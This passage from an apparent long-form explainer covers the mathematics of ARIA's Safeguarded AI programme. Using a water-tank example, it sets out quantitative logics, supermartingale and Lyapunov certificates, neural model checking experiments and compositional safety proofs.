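An absolute limit on harm can be impossible to meet where harm is common anyway. Some patients in a clinical trial may die whatever an AI recommends. A limit on *added* harm avoids this problem. For the tank, doing nothing means leaving the pump off, which leads to an overflow in 88 per cent of runs. With the limit from Dalrymple's example, the requirement is:

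P(the tank overflows under the controller, but would not have done with the pump off) ≤ 1/10,000

The chances that the level rises or falls aren't enough to determine whether the always-on controller meets this requirement. Suppose the weather determines whether the level rises, and the weather is the same whether the pump is on or off. Any rain that raises the level with the pump on would also raise it with the pump off. So whenever the tank overflows with the pump on, it would also have overflowed with the pump off, and the added harm is zero.

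But suppose chance affects the two cases independently. The tank overflows with the pump on in 0.68 per cent of runs, and it would have stayed safe with the pump off in 12.4 per cent. The chance of both is the product, about 8.5 in 10,000, which is well over the limit. Both versions give the water the same chance of rising in every minute, so a world model for this kind of requirement also has to include which causes would have stayed the same if the action had been different.

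A controller that never starts the pump adds no harm by this comparison, even though it floods the floor in 88 per cent of runs. Engineers would still need to require separately that the controller do its job, and to define harm, which is easy for a tank and much harder for a general-purpose AI.

### Formulas that return a number

The formulas so far are either true or false. In a quantitative logic, a formula returns a number that shows by how much it holds or fails.

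In the earlier example, the levels in the four minutes were 2, 5, 8 and 7. They meet the requirement "below 10" with 8, 5, 2 and 3 to spare. The requirement has to hold in every minute, so its margin is the smallest of these, 2. They meet the requirement "at least 1" with 1, 4, 7 and 6 to spare, so its margin is 1. The margin for both requirements together is the smaller of the two, 1. For "or" and "in some minute", the rule takes the largest number instead. A negative margin means the requirement fails.

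The margin helps when engineers train a neural network to control the tank. Training changes the network's weights a little at a time, in whichever direction improves a score. If one version of the network lets the level reach 11 and another lets it reach 20, both fail a true-or-false test, so they score the same and training has no direction to follow. Their margins are −1 and −10, so training can move towards the first.

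The problem with taking the smallest number is that only the worst requirement in the worst minute affects the score. In the example, the peak could rise from 8 to 9 without changing the combined margin of 1, so training would receive no signal about the "below 10" requirement until the tank was close to overflowing.

An ideal "and" would have three properties:

- "A and A" has the same value as A.
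- Grouping makes no difference, so "(A and B) and C" equals "A and (B and C)".
- Improving either part always improves the whole.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation on numbers has all three properties. Suppose one did, and write a∧b for the value it gives "A and B". By the first two properties, a∧(a∧b) = (a∧a)∧b = a∧b. By the third, two different numbers in the second place can't give the same result, so a∧b = b. The same argument from the other side gives a∧b = a. Any two numbers would then be equal, which is impossible.

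### What Quantitative Predicate Logic adds

The main published result of Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey's project on Quantitative Predicate Logic is a logic called Quantitative Linear Logic, which gives up the first of the three properties. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use lower numbers for truer statements. Turned round to match the margins above, their "and" is:

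a ∧ b = −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

The number p sets the hardness. As p grows, the result approaches the smaller of a and b. For the margins 2 and 1, it is 0.69 when p = 1 and 0.999 when p = 5. At p = 1, "below 10" supplies 27 per cent of the training signal and "at least 1" supplies 73 per cent, so the tighter requirement has more influence on training. At p = 5, the share of "below 10" drops below 1 per cent. The drawback is that repeating a requirement lowers its value. "A and A" is lower than A by (log 2)/p, which is 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 5.

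The logic has another kind of "and", which adds the numbers. It comes from linear logic, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in the 1980s to treat statements as resources that nobody can freely copy or discard. Addition suits quantities that accumulate, such as the errors of two independent gauges. It would be a poor way to combine the tank's requirements, because a margin of 2 on one would outweigh a failure by 1 on the other.

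*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) gives a logical meaning to every value of a network's loss, the score that training tries to lower. For DL2, an earlier logic for training networks, the known theorem is that a network satisfies its specification exactly when its loss is 0. The theorem rarely applies, because in practice the loss almost never reaches exactly 0. Capucci and colleagues instead give every proof a number that measures its validity. With p = 1, for example, the obvious proof that "A or A" implies A has validity 1/2. They then prove that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the specification follows from the facts about the network, so a loss of 0.69 gives a degree of 1/2.

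Their theorem covers "and", "or", "not" and "if", but not "for every" or "there exists", which many specifications need. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that adding these often costs a quantitative logic either its completeness or its continuity. Capucci has proposed interpreting them as p-means. The p-mean of n numbers is

((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the largest number. If the numbers measure violations, increasing p moves the requirement from "small on average" towards "small in every case".

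*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) observed that recent quantitative logics "have yet to prove their practical importance" in machine learning. Experiments by Flinkow and colleagues provide some evidence that Quantitative Linear Logic helps. They trained small image classifiers with several logics, then used the verifier Marabou to try to prove that each network met its specification near each test image. One specification required a network to keep recognising a handwritten digit after any small change to the image. Marabou proved this for 46 per cent of the images after training with Quantitative Linear Logic, 10 per cent with DL2, and none with any of the others. Accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly, from 97.6 per cent without any logic to 96.1 per cent.

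In the same experiment, the networks trained with fuzzy logics, an older family of many-valued logics, resisted a standard attack on more than 92 per cent of images. Marabou did not prove the networks safe on any of those images and left fewer than 1 per cent undecided, so it must have found a harmful change for nearly all of them. An engineer who relied on the attack would have trusted networks that were unsafe on nearly every image.

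The improvement varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points around the 46 per cent. On a specification without any "and" or "or", a logic designed for control systems did exactly as well. On a set of pictures of dice, where the network must never report two opposite faces at once, the new logic succeeded 15 per cent of the time and the control logic 11 per cent. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments "purely demonstrative". They also have not proved that a low enough loss guarantees that the network meets the original specification. At p = 1, a soft "or" can come out positive when both its parts narrowly fail, so the network still needs a separate proof after training.

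### How far apart two behaviours are

Numbers can also measure the difference between two systems. Suppose the waterworks replaces its pump, and the water level now rises with probability 0.35 instead of 1/3. The engineers want to know whether the old safety proof still holds, but a test for exact equivalence would only show that the pumps differ, which they already know.

A behavioural distance limits how much a risk can change when one model replaces another. If no event's probability differs by more than ε between two models, then a risk of 0.68 per cent in one is at most 0.68 per cent plus ε in the other. The tank still meets its specification after any replacement with an ε of up to about 0.3 percentage points. The new pump exceeds that limit because it raises the overflow risk to 1.11 per cent, even though it changes the chance of the level rising in any single minute by less than 2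 percentage points. Small differences accumulate over a run, so a useful theory has to bound the difference between whole behaviours.

Filippo Bonchi's project at Pisa is about such bounds. His team wants to extend the existing theory to a "monoidal" setting, which assumes only that systems can run one after another or side by side. The usual setting also lets a modeller copy and discard things freely. Copying matters for distances because an approximate component's error may count twice if a model uses the component twice.

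*A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (2026) gives a complete set of rules for deriving bounds on distances between string diagrams. It covers processes with unpredictable choices but no probabilities, and is presented as a first step towards probabilistic ones. A common distance for processes without probabilities is 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of steps before two systems can be told apart. Two controllers that first differ after five steps are 1/32 apart. That definition suits many purposes but is dangerous for the tank, because two controllers that differ only in a flood after 20 minutes would be about a millionth apart.

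### Specifications that survive composition

Properties of a whole system, such as reachability, often don't follow from the same properties of its parts. Matteo Capucci's own project set out to classify and connect specification logics by studying how a system's construction relates to its behaviour. In conference notes, Myers says the work starts from the idea that a specification is a condition on a system's possible behaviours, and that the temporal operators come from the mathematics of time intervals.

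Capucci does not seem to have published the full classification, but *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Capucci, 2025) sorts the ways in which composition can fail. One is that the whole has behaviours that can't be obtained by combining the behaviours of its parts. Suppose an engineer lists the routes that water can take through each half of a pipe network, then joins each route through the left half to a route through the right half. She will miss any route that crosses into the right half, returns to the left and crosses again. The other failure is that different combinations of the parts' behaviours become the same in the whole. If a model of the network records only where water enters and leaves, two routes with the same entry and exit points count as one, even if they run through different inner pipes.

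For safety the missing routes are much worse, since merging two harmless routes can't create a harmful one.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, describe a form of specification that composes well. Each component has a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. It must satisfy two conditions:

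1. If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
2. If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

The earlier pair of tanks, one draining into the other, fits this form. The lower tank assumes that at most 1 unit of water arrives each minute, and the upper tank guarantees that it releases no more than that. But if an engineer connects a second upper tank to the same inlet, 2 units a minute may arrive, and the lower tank's assumption fails even though no tank is faulty.

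Capucci and Myers therefore require the wiring to satisfy a condition too. The parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply every part's assumption, and the parts' guarantees must imply the guarantee of the whole. If the parts and the wiring all pass, so does the whole. This works even for two tanks that feed each other, where each tank's safety depends on the other's guarantee. A tank's output depends only on its present state, so the reasoning is not circular. If both tanks are safe now, their outputs meet their guarantees, which keeps both tanks safe a minute later.

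The framework covers differential equations, machines that move in steps, and some random processes. It is abstract algebra so far, and Capucci and Myers leave the software to later work.

### Programs that interact, toss coins and use resources

World models and controllers are also programs, with faults that a formula about water levels can't describe. Suppose a controller tries at most three times to start the pump by radio. Each "start" message gets through with probability 0.9, and if it does, the pump always manages to acknowledge it. Four projects in Dalrymple's list are about different properties of programs like this one.

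Nobuko Yoshida's project at Oxford was about session types, which describe who sends what to whom, and in which order. Here the controller sends "start", then either receives an acknowledgement and stops or times out and tries again. If another programmer writes pump software that waits for a "ready" message first, both machines could wait for ever. A compiler can reject that pair of programs before anyone installs them. Yoshida's team planned to add probabilities to the types, such as the 0.9 and 0.1 in this example, and to interpret the types as probabilistic Petri nets.

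Alexandra Silva and Noam Zilberstein worked with Outcome Logic, which can describe several outcomes of a program at once. A traditional program logic states what is true of every possible result. For the radio program the strongest such statement is that the pump is either running or off, which is useless. In Outcome Logic the statement can be:

{pump off} start the pump {running with probability 0.999, off with probability 0.001}

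It shows that the program usually works and that the fault is real, whereas a warning from a cautious analysis might be a false alarm.

Their project aimed to extend the logic to programs that both use randomness and run side by side. This combination is difficult for the same reason as the coin game in the discussion of chance and ignorance. Suppose one program tosses a coin while two others write "heads" and "tails" to the same place in memory. The second value written replaces the first, and the computer's scheduler determines the order. If that order can depend on the coin toss, the chance that the memory matches the coin could be anything from 0 to 1.

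Alex Kavvos, at Bristol, works on logics that record how a change happened. In the usual Kripke semantics, which logicians use for words such as "necessarily" and "possibly", a model records only which states can follow which, for example that a water tank can go from level 3 to level 4. The two-dimensional version also records the evidence for each change, so it distinguishes a rise caused by rain from one caused by an open valve. Kavvos wants proofs in these logics to serve as certificates.

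His project's current title refers to event structures, which record which events cause others and which exclude each other. If two pumps, A and B, need repair, two crews could mend them independently, or one crew could mend them in either order. The possible sequences are the same in both cases, A then B or B then A. An event structure can distinguish the two cases, which matters if the engineers need to know whether one crew's absence would delay both repairs.

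Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard, at Kent, use types to limit the resources a program uses. A graded type includes the kind of data and a quantity, such as the average number of messages a program sends. A radio program that always sends one message, sends a second with probability 0.1 and a third with probability 0.01 has an average of 1.11. Two such programs in a row average 2.22. If an engineer allows an average of only 1.1 messages per start, the compiler should report an error without running the program. Rajani and Orchard want to do this for machine-learning programs that make random decisions and pass functions to other functions.

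ARIA now lists Yoshida's and Silva's projects as closed and the other two as active.

### Who chooses the limit

The 1/100 in the tank's specification has no mathematical justification. People who live beside the tank would probably prefer 1 in 10,000, while customers who pay for the pumps might accept 1 in 50. "Doing nothing" is also open to interpretation. It could mean leaving the pump off or keeping the current operator, and a controller might pass one comparison and fail the other.

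ARIA gave these questions their own technical area, TA1.4, and issued a separate call for social scientists. Ammann wants procedures that let different groups deliberate about acceptable risk, and "quantitative bargaining solutions" for combining their preferences, even when those preferences are only partly known.

The best-known bargaining solution, John Nash's, picks the option with the largest product of gains, where each side's gain is how much better it does than it would without an agreement. Suppose the residents and the customers can choose between three limits, each needing a more expensive pump than the last.

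| Limit on overflow risk | Residents' gain | Customers' gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 14 |

The three options have equal sums, but Nash's rule selects 1 in 1,000. Suppose that without an agreement the residents could go to court and win something worth 3. Their gains from the three limits fall to −2, 1 and 4. They would refuse the first, and the products for the other two become 5 and 8, so the rule selects 1 in 10,000. The flood would do the same damage, and the limit is ten times stricter only because the residents have a better alternative. People without access to a court would get the looser limit from the same formula. Someone has to decide whether that is fair before a checker can use the number.

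## Certificates that a controller is safe

Once people agree on a limit, someone has to show that a controller keeps to it. For the tank in the gatekeeper example, the certificate needed only eleven numbers, one for each level. A real waterworks has infinitely many possible levels, so its certificate has to be a formula or a neural network that gives a number for any level. Several of the 22 projects were about finding and checking such functions.

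### Lyapunov and barrier functions

In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove, without solving a system's equations, that the system settles down. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state. It is zero at the steady state and positive everywhere else, and it falls as the system runs.

The two connected tanks from earlier have a steady state at levels 6 and 4. If u is the inlet tank's height above 6 and v is the outlet tank's height above 4, their equations become u′ = −u + v and v′ = u − 1.5v. Try V = u² + v². Its rate of change is:

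V′ = 2u·u′ + 2v·v′ = −2(u − v)² − v²

This is negative unless u and v are both zero, so the levels always return to 6 and 4. The proof doesn't require calculating the levels at any particular time. Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025), in *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, call Lyapunov's conditions the most powerful method for checking the stability of nonlinear systems and restate the theory using category theory.

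The same function rules out some overflows. V is at least 16 when u reaches 4 and the inlet tank overflows, and at least 36 when v reaches 6 and the outlet tank overflows. Since V never rises, neither tank can overflow if V starts below 16. For example, V is 8 if the levels start at 8 and 6. If both levels start at 9.8, as in the earlier example of an overflow, V is about 48, which is too high to rule out an overflow.

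A barrier function is low at every permitted starting state and high at every dangerous state, and the system can never move from a low value to a high one. Barrier functions also work for systems that never settle down.

Random rain can raise the water level in any minute, so a function that has to fall at every step is of little use. A supermartingale can rise at some steps, as long as it doesn't rise on average.

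### The tank with a worn pump

Suppose the pump has worn, so that with the pump on the level rises with probability 0.4 and falls with probability 0.6. The run starts at level 2, and the pump shuts down for good if the tank empties. The old certificate, whose numbers doubled from one level to the next, no longer passes. At level 9 its number is 0.5, but the average of the next number is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. A function that grows by half at each level does pass:

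V(x) = 1.5^(x − 10)

average next value = 0.4 × 1.5·V(x) + 0.6 × V(x)/1.5 = 0.6·V(x) + 0.4·V(x) = V(x)

V therefore stays constant on average. It is never negative and equals 1 at an overflow, so the chance of ever overflowing is at most V(2) = (2/3)⁸, or about 3.9 per cent. The exact chance is about 2.2 per cent, so a valid certificate can be too loose to show that a controller meets a strict limit. This one overstates the risk because V is 0.017 for an empty tank, which can no longer overflow. Subtracting 0.017 from every value and rescaling so that level 10 is 1 again gives the exact answer.

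Now suppose the engineers know only that the chance of rising, p, is between 0.3 and 0.4. The average next value is (2/3 + 5p/6)·V(x), which equals V(x) when p is 0.4 and about 0.92·V(x) when p is 0.3. The function therefore never rises on average for any pump in the range, and the limit of 3.9 per cent holds for the whole credal set. It holds even if p changes from minute to minute, because the check covers one minute at a time.

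If an operator adds a unit of water whenever the tank is empty, V rises from 0.017 at level 0 to 0.026 at level 1, so the certificate fails at level 0. It should fail, because the tank is now certain to overflow eventually. Each time the operator adds a unit, the water has a 0.9 per cent chance of reaching level 10 before the tank empties again, and this cycle repeats until the tank overflows. On average, that takes about ten hours.

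The engineers can still calculate an upper limit on the risk over a fixed period. If a function rises by at most c a minute on average, the chance of an overflow within N minutes is at most the function's starting value plus c × N. For V, this gives a useless limit of 56 per cent for the first hour. A better function, based on the average time until an overflow, gives about 10 per cent. Both limits are correct, but the second function takes more work to find.

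### Learning a certificate

Checking V took one line of algebra, but nothing in the tank's rules showed that we should use the number 1.5. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), engineers usually design Lyapunov functions by hand, often as a kind of energy based on the system's physics. This works for a pendulum, but physics is less helpful when the controller is a neural network.

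Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, automated the search with a loop of three steps:

1. A learner trains a small neural network to satisfy the certificate's conditions on a sample of states.
2. A solver looks for any state, in the sample or not, where the conditions fail. It is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once.
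3. If the solver finds such a state, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

Suppose the learner tries functions of the form b^(x − 10) for the tank, starting with b = 2. The solver might return level 9, where the function's value rises on average. The learner then tries b = 1.25, which passes but proves only that the risk is at most 17 per cent. Proving a limit of 5 per cent requires b to be above about 1.45 and no greater than 1.5. The search is easy with one unknown number, but with thousands the learner may never find values that work everywhere.

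Researchers soon used the loop for other tasks. In *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021), Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert used it to prove that programs finish. Their certificates are ranking functions, which fall as the program runs but can't fall for ever. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues trained a neural controller and its certificate together. The certificate gave a minimum probability that the controller would reach a target without entering a dangerous region. They tested the method on three control tasks with random disturbances.

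*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects these certificates to the value functions that reinforcement learning already produces. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards and penalties, and its value function estimates the total future reward or penalty from each state. If the only penalty is 1 for an overflow, the exact value at each level is the chance of an overflow, which is the tightest possible certificate. Training only approximates the value function, so the solver still has to check the result.

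### Requirements on endless runs

Mirco Giacobbe's project, with Diptarko Roy and Alessandro Abate, set out to extend supermartingales to temporal logic. Many requirements are about things that must keep happening. For example, G F (level = 0) requires the tank to be empty again and again, so that inspectors can look at its floor. A requirement on endless runs is called ω-regular if a finite automaton can monitor it. The ω-regular requirements include everything that G, F, X and U can express.

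Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, published the first supermartingale certificate for all such requirements. It rests on Streett conditions, which say that if A happens infinitely often, then B does too. The certificate is a function V that is never negative and satisfies:

average next value of V ≤ V − ε·[A] + M·[B]

Here [A] is 1 if A holds now and 0 otherwise, [B] is defined the same way, and ε and M are fixed positive numbers. If B happened only finitely often, V could rise by only a limited total amount, while each occurrence of A would lower it by at least ε on average. Since V can't go below zero, A would have to stop happening too. Abate and his colleagues use a theorem by Robbins and Siegmund to make this argument rigorous for random processes.

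In the example of the tank that the operator refills, suppose that any overflow spills away and leaves the level at 9 a minute later. Let A be "not empty", B be "empty" and V be the level. V falls by an average of 0.2 a minute at levels 1 to 9 and by 1 a minute at level 10, and it rises by 1 when the tank is empty. The condition holds with ε = 0.2 and M = 1, so the tank is empty again and again with probability 1. For more complicated requirements, V also depends on the state of an automaton that monitors the run.

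The programme's specifications usually contain a probability below 1. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) therefore added upper and lower bounds on probabilities, by combining a certificate that the system probably stays in some region with one that works inside it. For the tank with the worn pump and no refills, V shows that the chance of ever reaching level 10 is at most 3.9 per cent. Below level 10 the water falls by 0.2 a minute on average, so any run that doesn't overflow must end with an empty tank. The probability that the tank empties without overflowing is therefore at least 96.1 per cent.

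A month later, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) published a certificate for the same class of requirements in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, and tested it on random walks much like the tank. Each group described its certificate as the first, so they probably worked independently. Both built prototypes, but tested them on examples far simpler than a power grid. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, studied whether a certificate exists whenever the requirement holds, a property called completeness.

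### The hardware experiments of 2024

The best experimental evidence for neural certificates comes from verifying computer chip designs. Engineers can't repair a chip after manufacture, so they use model checking, an automatic method of proving that every possible run of a design meets its specification. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), partly funded by Safeguarded AI, was the first paper to apply neural certificates to model checking.

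These designs involve no probabilities, so the certificates are ranking functions. One example is a buffer that repeatedly fills to 7 packets and then empties. To prove that it always fills again, a neural network can learn to compute the number of steps until the buffer is next full. This number falls by one at each step while the buffer isn't full. Since it can't go below zero, the buffer must eventually fill.

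Giacobbe and his colleagues took ten common designs, including display drivers and a serial transmitter, and varied their sizes to make 194 tasks. They trained each certificate on random runs, rounded its weights so that it used only whole-number arithmetic, and passed it to a solver. They compared their method with two academic model checkers, ABC and nuXmv, and two commercial tools, which they did not name. Each tool had five hours per task. One commercial tool solved nothing. The others solved the following numbers of tasks:

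| Method | Seven-segment display, delay and Gray-code designs (95 tasks) | Other seven designs (99 tasks) | Total (194 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 95 | 85 | 180 |
| Better commercial tool | 59 | 97 | 156 |
| nuXmv | 58 | 59 | 117 |
| ABC | 27 | 30 | 57 |

The neural method, a research prototype, beat mature software overall, but its lead over the better commercial tool came entirely from three designs, which supplied almost half the tasks. The commercial tool did better on the other seven. It solved all ten versions of a VGA display controller, and the neural method solved none because training got stuck. With a different mix of designs, the commercial tool might have come first. A chip designer would probably want to run both.

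The certificates used small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. For a design with five registers, such as the buffer, this gives about a hundred parameters for each state of the automaton.

Even so, checking a certificate took longer than training it on 97 per cent of tasks, and more than ten times as long on 46 per cent. Training usually took less than five minutes, and only four tasks needed a second round after the solver found a counterexample. These results complicate the usual claim that checking a certificate takes less computation than finding one. Checking the tank's eleven numbers takes nine small sums, but a chip may have more states than anyone could list, and the solver has to cover all of them together. Checking may still take much less computation than proving the requirement from scratch, but a gatekeeper for large systems will need either a powerful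 solver or certificates that spell out more of the proof.

The 2024 method could prove only liveness, which means that something good keeps happening. Ruling out an overflow requires a proof of safety, which means that something bad never happens. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, extended the method to safety by also learning an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state, excludes every bad state, and can never be left. In the always-on tank, a run of bad luck can always bring the water to level 10, so no invariant can exclude that level and the tank still needs a supermartingale.

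*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) also uses ranking functions, but combines them with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the secret information behind it. A chip company could use such a proof to convince a regulator that its design meets a requirement without handing over the design.

### Checking larger networks

The solver in the hardware experiments works with strings of bits of a fixed length. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), deciding whether a formula about such strings can be satisfied is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Engineers often get good results on such problems, but the solving time can grow suddenly when a network gets slightly larger.

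Bound propagation can handle much larger networks by giving up some precision. It uses the range of each input to compute a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose two neurons pass on the same water level, which is between 4 and 5, and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but the simplest version of the method doesn't track that the two levels are equal, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. If the range is too wide, the method fails to prove a requirement that is true.

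Verification software can also be wrong. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that tools in the annual competition for verifying neural networks have repeatedly given incorrect results. Its remedy is to make the verifier produce a certificate for its own reasoning, but so far this covers only networks whose neurons take two values. Such errors would be serious for a gatekeeper, because its safety guarantee depends on the checker being correct.

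Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard bound-propagation programs must fit a network's weights and bound matrices on a single graphics processor. They spread the work over several processors, as companies do when training large models. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* instead splits a network into pieces and verifies each piece under an assumption about its inputs. Either approach would help with larger controllers, but neither would come close to verifying a frontier model.

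Stefano Gogioso's project drew on quantum computing. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a list and a table are both tensors. Contracting a network of tensors means multiplying entries that share an index and adding up the results. Matrix multiplication is the simplest case, and Spivak's method for counting steady states is also a contraction.

*Multi-Tensor Contraction for XEB Verification of Quantum Circuits* (2021) explains that the order of the steps doesn't affect the result but can greatly affect the amount of computation. Suppose a tank has 100 possible levels, a list gives the chance of each level now, and a 100 × 100 table gives the chances of moving between levels in a minute. To find the chances two minutes from now, an engineer can apply the table to the list twice, which takes 20,000 multiplications. If she instead multiplies the table by itself and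 then applies the result to the list, she needs 1,010,000.

A tensor can also record logical facts. If a neuron has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, a table can describe it completely, with a 1 for each combination that can occur and a 0 for the rest. Another table can mark the outputs that violate a specification. Contracting the whole network then counts the violations, and a count of zero proves that the specification holds.

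Gogioso wanted to adapt the algorithms that find efficient orders for simulating quantum circuits, but some networks may have no efficient order. If 50 two-valued wires are open at once, the array has about a million billion entries. This is likely to be a problem in ordinary neural networks, where every neuron in one layer often feeds every neuron in the next.

Statistics can help where exhaustive checking takes too much computation. Alessandro Abate's project, SAINT (short for "Safe AI ageNTs"), aims to combine solvers with "probably approximately correct" guarantees. If a controller passes about 6,900 independent random tests without a failure, an engineer can be 99.9 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. The number of tests needed does not depend on the controller's size. But the guarantee covers only conditions drawn in the same way as the tests, a weakness Dalrymple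 had complained of in ordinary evaluations. This might matter less if a solver handled the most dangerous conditions and random tests covered the rest.

SAINT also aims to certify an agent against several models and specifications at once. The function V for the worn pump is a small example, since it covers every case where the chance of rising is between 0.3 and 0.4.

### Joining models of different types

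Radu Calinescu's project at York uses probabilistic model checkers, which calculate the chance that a model meets a requirement, so nobody has to invent a certificate. Existing tools usually accept only one type of model at a time, and Calinescu's framework, ULTIMATE, coordinates these tools.

Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, give the example of a robot that helps a person with limited mobility put on a coat. It needs four models:

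- The first gives the chance that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds.
- The second gives the accuracy of the software that judges whether the person is content.
- The third decides how often that software should use a fast classifier or a slower, more accurate one.
- The fourth chooses whether to dress the person quickly or slowly, although the robot can't observe directly how the person feels.

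Suppose the robot tries to pick up the coat at random times, every 30 seconds on average, and never gives up. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, the robot's chance of success within 90 seconds is 1 − e^(−2.4), or about 91 per cent. This result is one of the inputs to the fourth model.

The second and third models depend on each other. The software's accuracy depends on how often it uses each classifier, and the third model sets that frequency based on the accuracy. ULTIMATE finds such loops, works out an order for the calculations, and calls a numerical solver where no simple order exists. It can also estimate unknown probabilities from test data and expert judgement.

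But passing a single probability from one model to another can hide a common cause of failure. Poor lighting might make the robot drop the coat and misread the person's face. If each task succeeds 90 per cent of the time, both succeed 81 per cent of the time when the failures are independent, but 90 per cent when the same dark rooms cause all the failures. Assuming independence is cautious here, but it would be dangerous for a main pump and a backup that share a power supply, because it would understate the chance that both fail.

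### Joining proofs of stability

Compositional proofs avoid calculating with all the models at once, but stability is hard to prove this way. The earlier systems x′ = −x + 2y and y′ = −y + 2x are each stable alone but unstable together. Capucci and Myers state a condition under which this cannot happen.

To see how it works, replace the 2 in both equations with a positive number k. Measure the first system by φ = x² and the second by ψ = y². For the first system, φ′ = −2x² + 2kxy. Since 2kxy is never more than x² + k²y², and the same argument works for the second system:

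φ′ ≤ −φ + k²·ψ

ψ′ ≤ −ψ + k²·φ

Each measure falls on its own but rises when the other system pushes on it. Adding the two lines gives:

(φ + ψ)′ ≤ −(1 − k²)·(φ + ψ)

If k is less than 1, the sum always falls, so it is a Lyapunov function for the connected system. For instance, the system is stable when k = 1/2, but the sum can grow when k = 2.

Capucci and Myers give the wiring a "slack" λ, where λ(s) limits how much the parts can push on one another when their combined measure is s. Here λ(s) = k²·s. They require s − λ(s) to be zero at s = 0 and to increase strictly and without limit as s increases, so k must be less than 1. For k = 2, s − λ(s) is −3s, which decreases.

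Control engineers call this kind of requirement a small-gain condition, and *On an Abstraction of Lyapunov and Lagrange Stability* (2025) proves a very general version of it. The two connected water tanks meet the condition. A lasting change of 1 unit in the outlet tank eventually produces a change of 1 in the inlet tank, and a change of 1 in the inlet tank produces a change of 2/3 in the outlet tank, so a disturbance that goes round the loop comes back smaller.

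The condition can also reject stable systems. If the second equation is y′ = −y − 2x, the two pushes oppose each other, and x² + y² falls steadily. But the separate bounds on φ and ψ don't account for the direction of each push, so the slack is still 4s and the proofs don't combine. The engineer would have to analyse the connected system as a whole, or find better measures for the parts.

Capucci and Myers also prove that if a detailed system maps to a simpler one that has a certificate, the detailed system has one too. For a waterworks with 20 identical pumps, a model that only counts the broken ones has 21 states instead of more than a million. An engineer who certifies the smaller model doesn't have to certify the larger one separately, provided the map between them is exact.

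They hope to extend this work to the supermartingales of Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, which would let engineers combine proofs about probabilities and temporal logic. Engineers can already combine proofs for tasks that follow one another. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) splits a long task into stages, each with its own neural controller and supermartingale. If one stage fails with probability at most 1 per cent and the next with at most 2 per cent, the whole task fails with probability at most 3 per cent. Tanks that feed each other are harder, because both run at once and each one's risk depends on the other.

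## From twenty-two projects to one toolkit

Engineers cannot work with 22 separate theories. Anyone who wants to prove that a waterworks is safe needs a world model, a specification and a certificate written in compatible languages, and programmers need one exact description of those languages before they can write a checker. ARIA therefore wanted the theory strand to end in a single document, which it describes in its list of projects as a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages, for the other technical areas to use.

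Most grants lasted a year, during which each team explored its own problem. The plan was to merge their work later. According to Baez, David Jaz Myers was supposed to integrate all their formalisms, which "would be a huge job".

Liell-Cock and Staton describe an uncertain process by a list of distributions, one for each set of answers to its named choices. Quantitative Linear Logic gives each requirement a single number. To use both in one model, someone has to decide what number a requirement gets when some of the probabilities are unknown, then prove that the rule still works when systems are joined. Twenty-two formalisms make 231 pairs, and many of them would raise a similar question.

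### The narrowing of November 2025

In November 2025, 60 people met in Edinburgh for the programme. Baez was a ten-minute walk away and stayed out of it, but he described the new plan in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth. Dalrymple had recently changed course. All but a few of the teams were now outside the main project and could "do whatever they want". The main project kept three parts:

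- The categorical core is software for programming directly with the concepts of category theory. Baez thought that Amar Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others would build it.
- DOTS is the general framework for building systems out of smaller ones.
- Example applications would try the framework out. Jade Master would build one of them, on coloured Petri nets.

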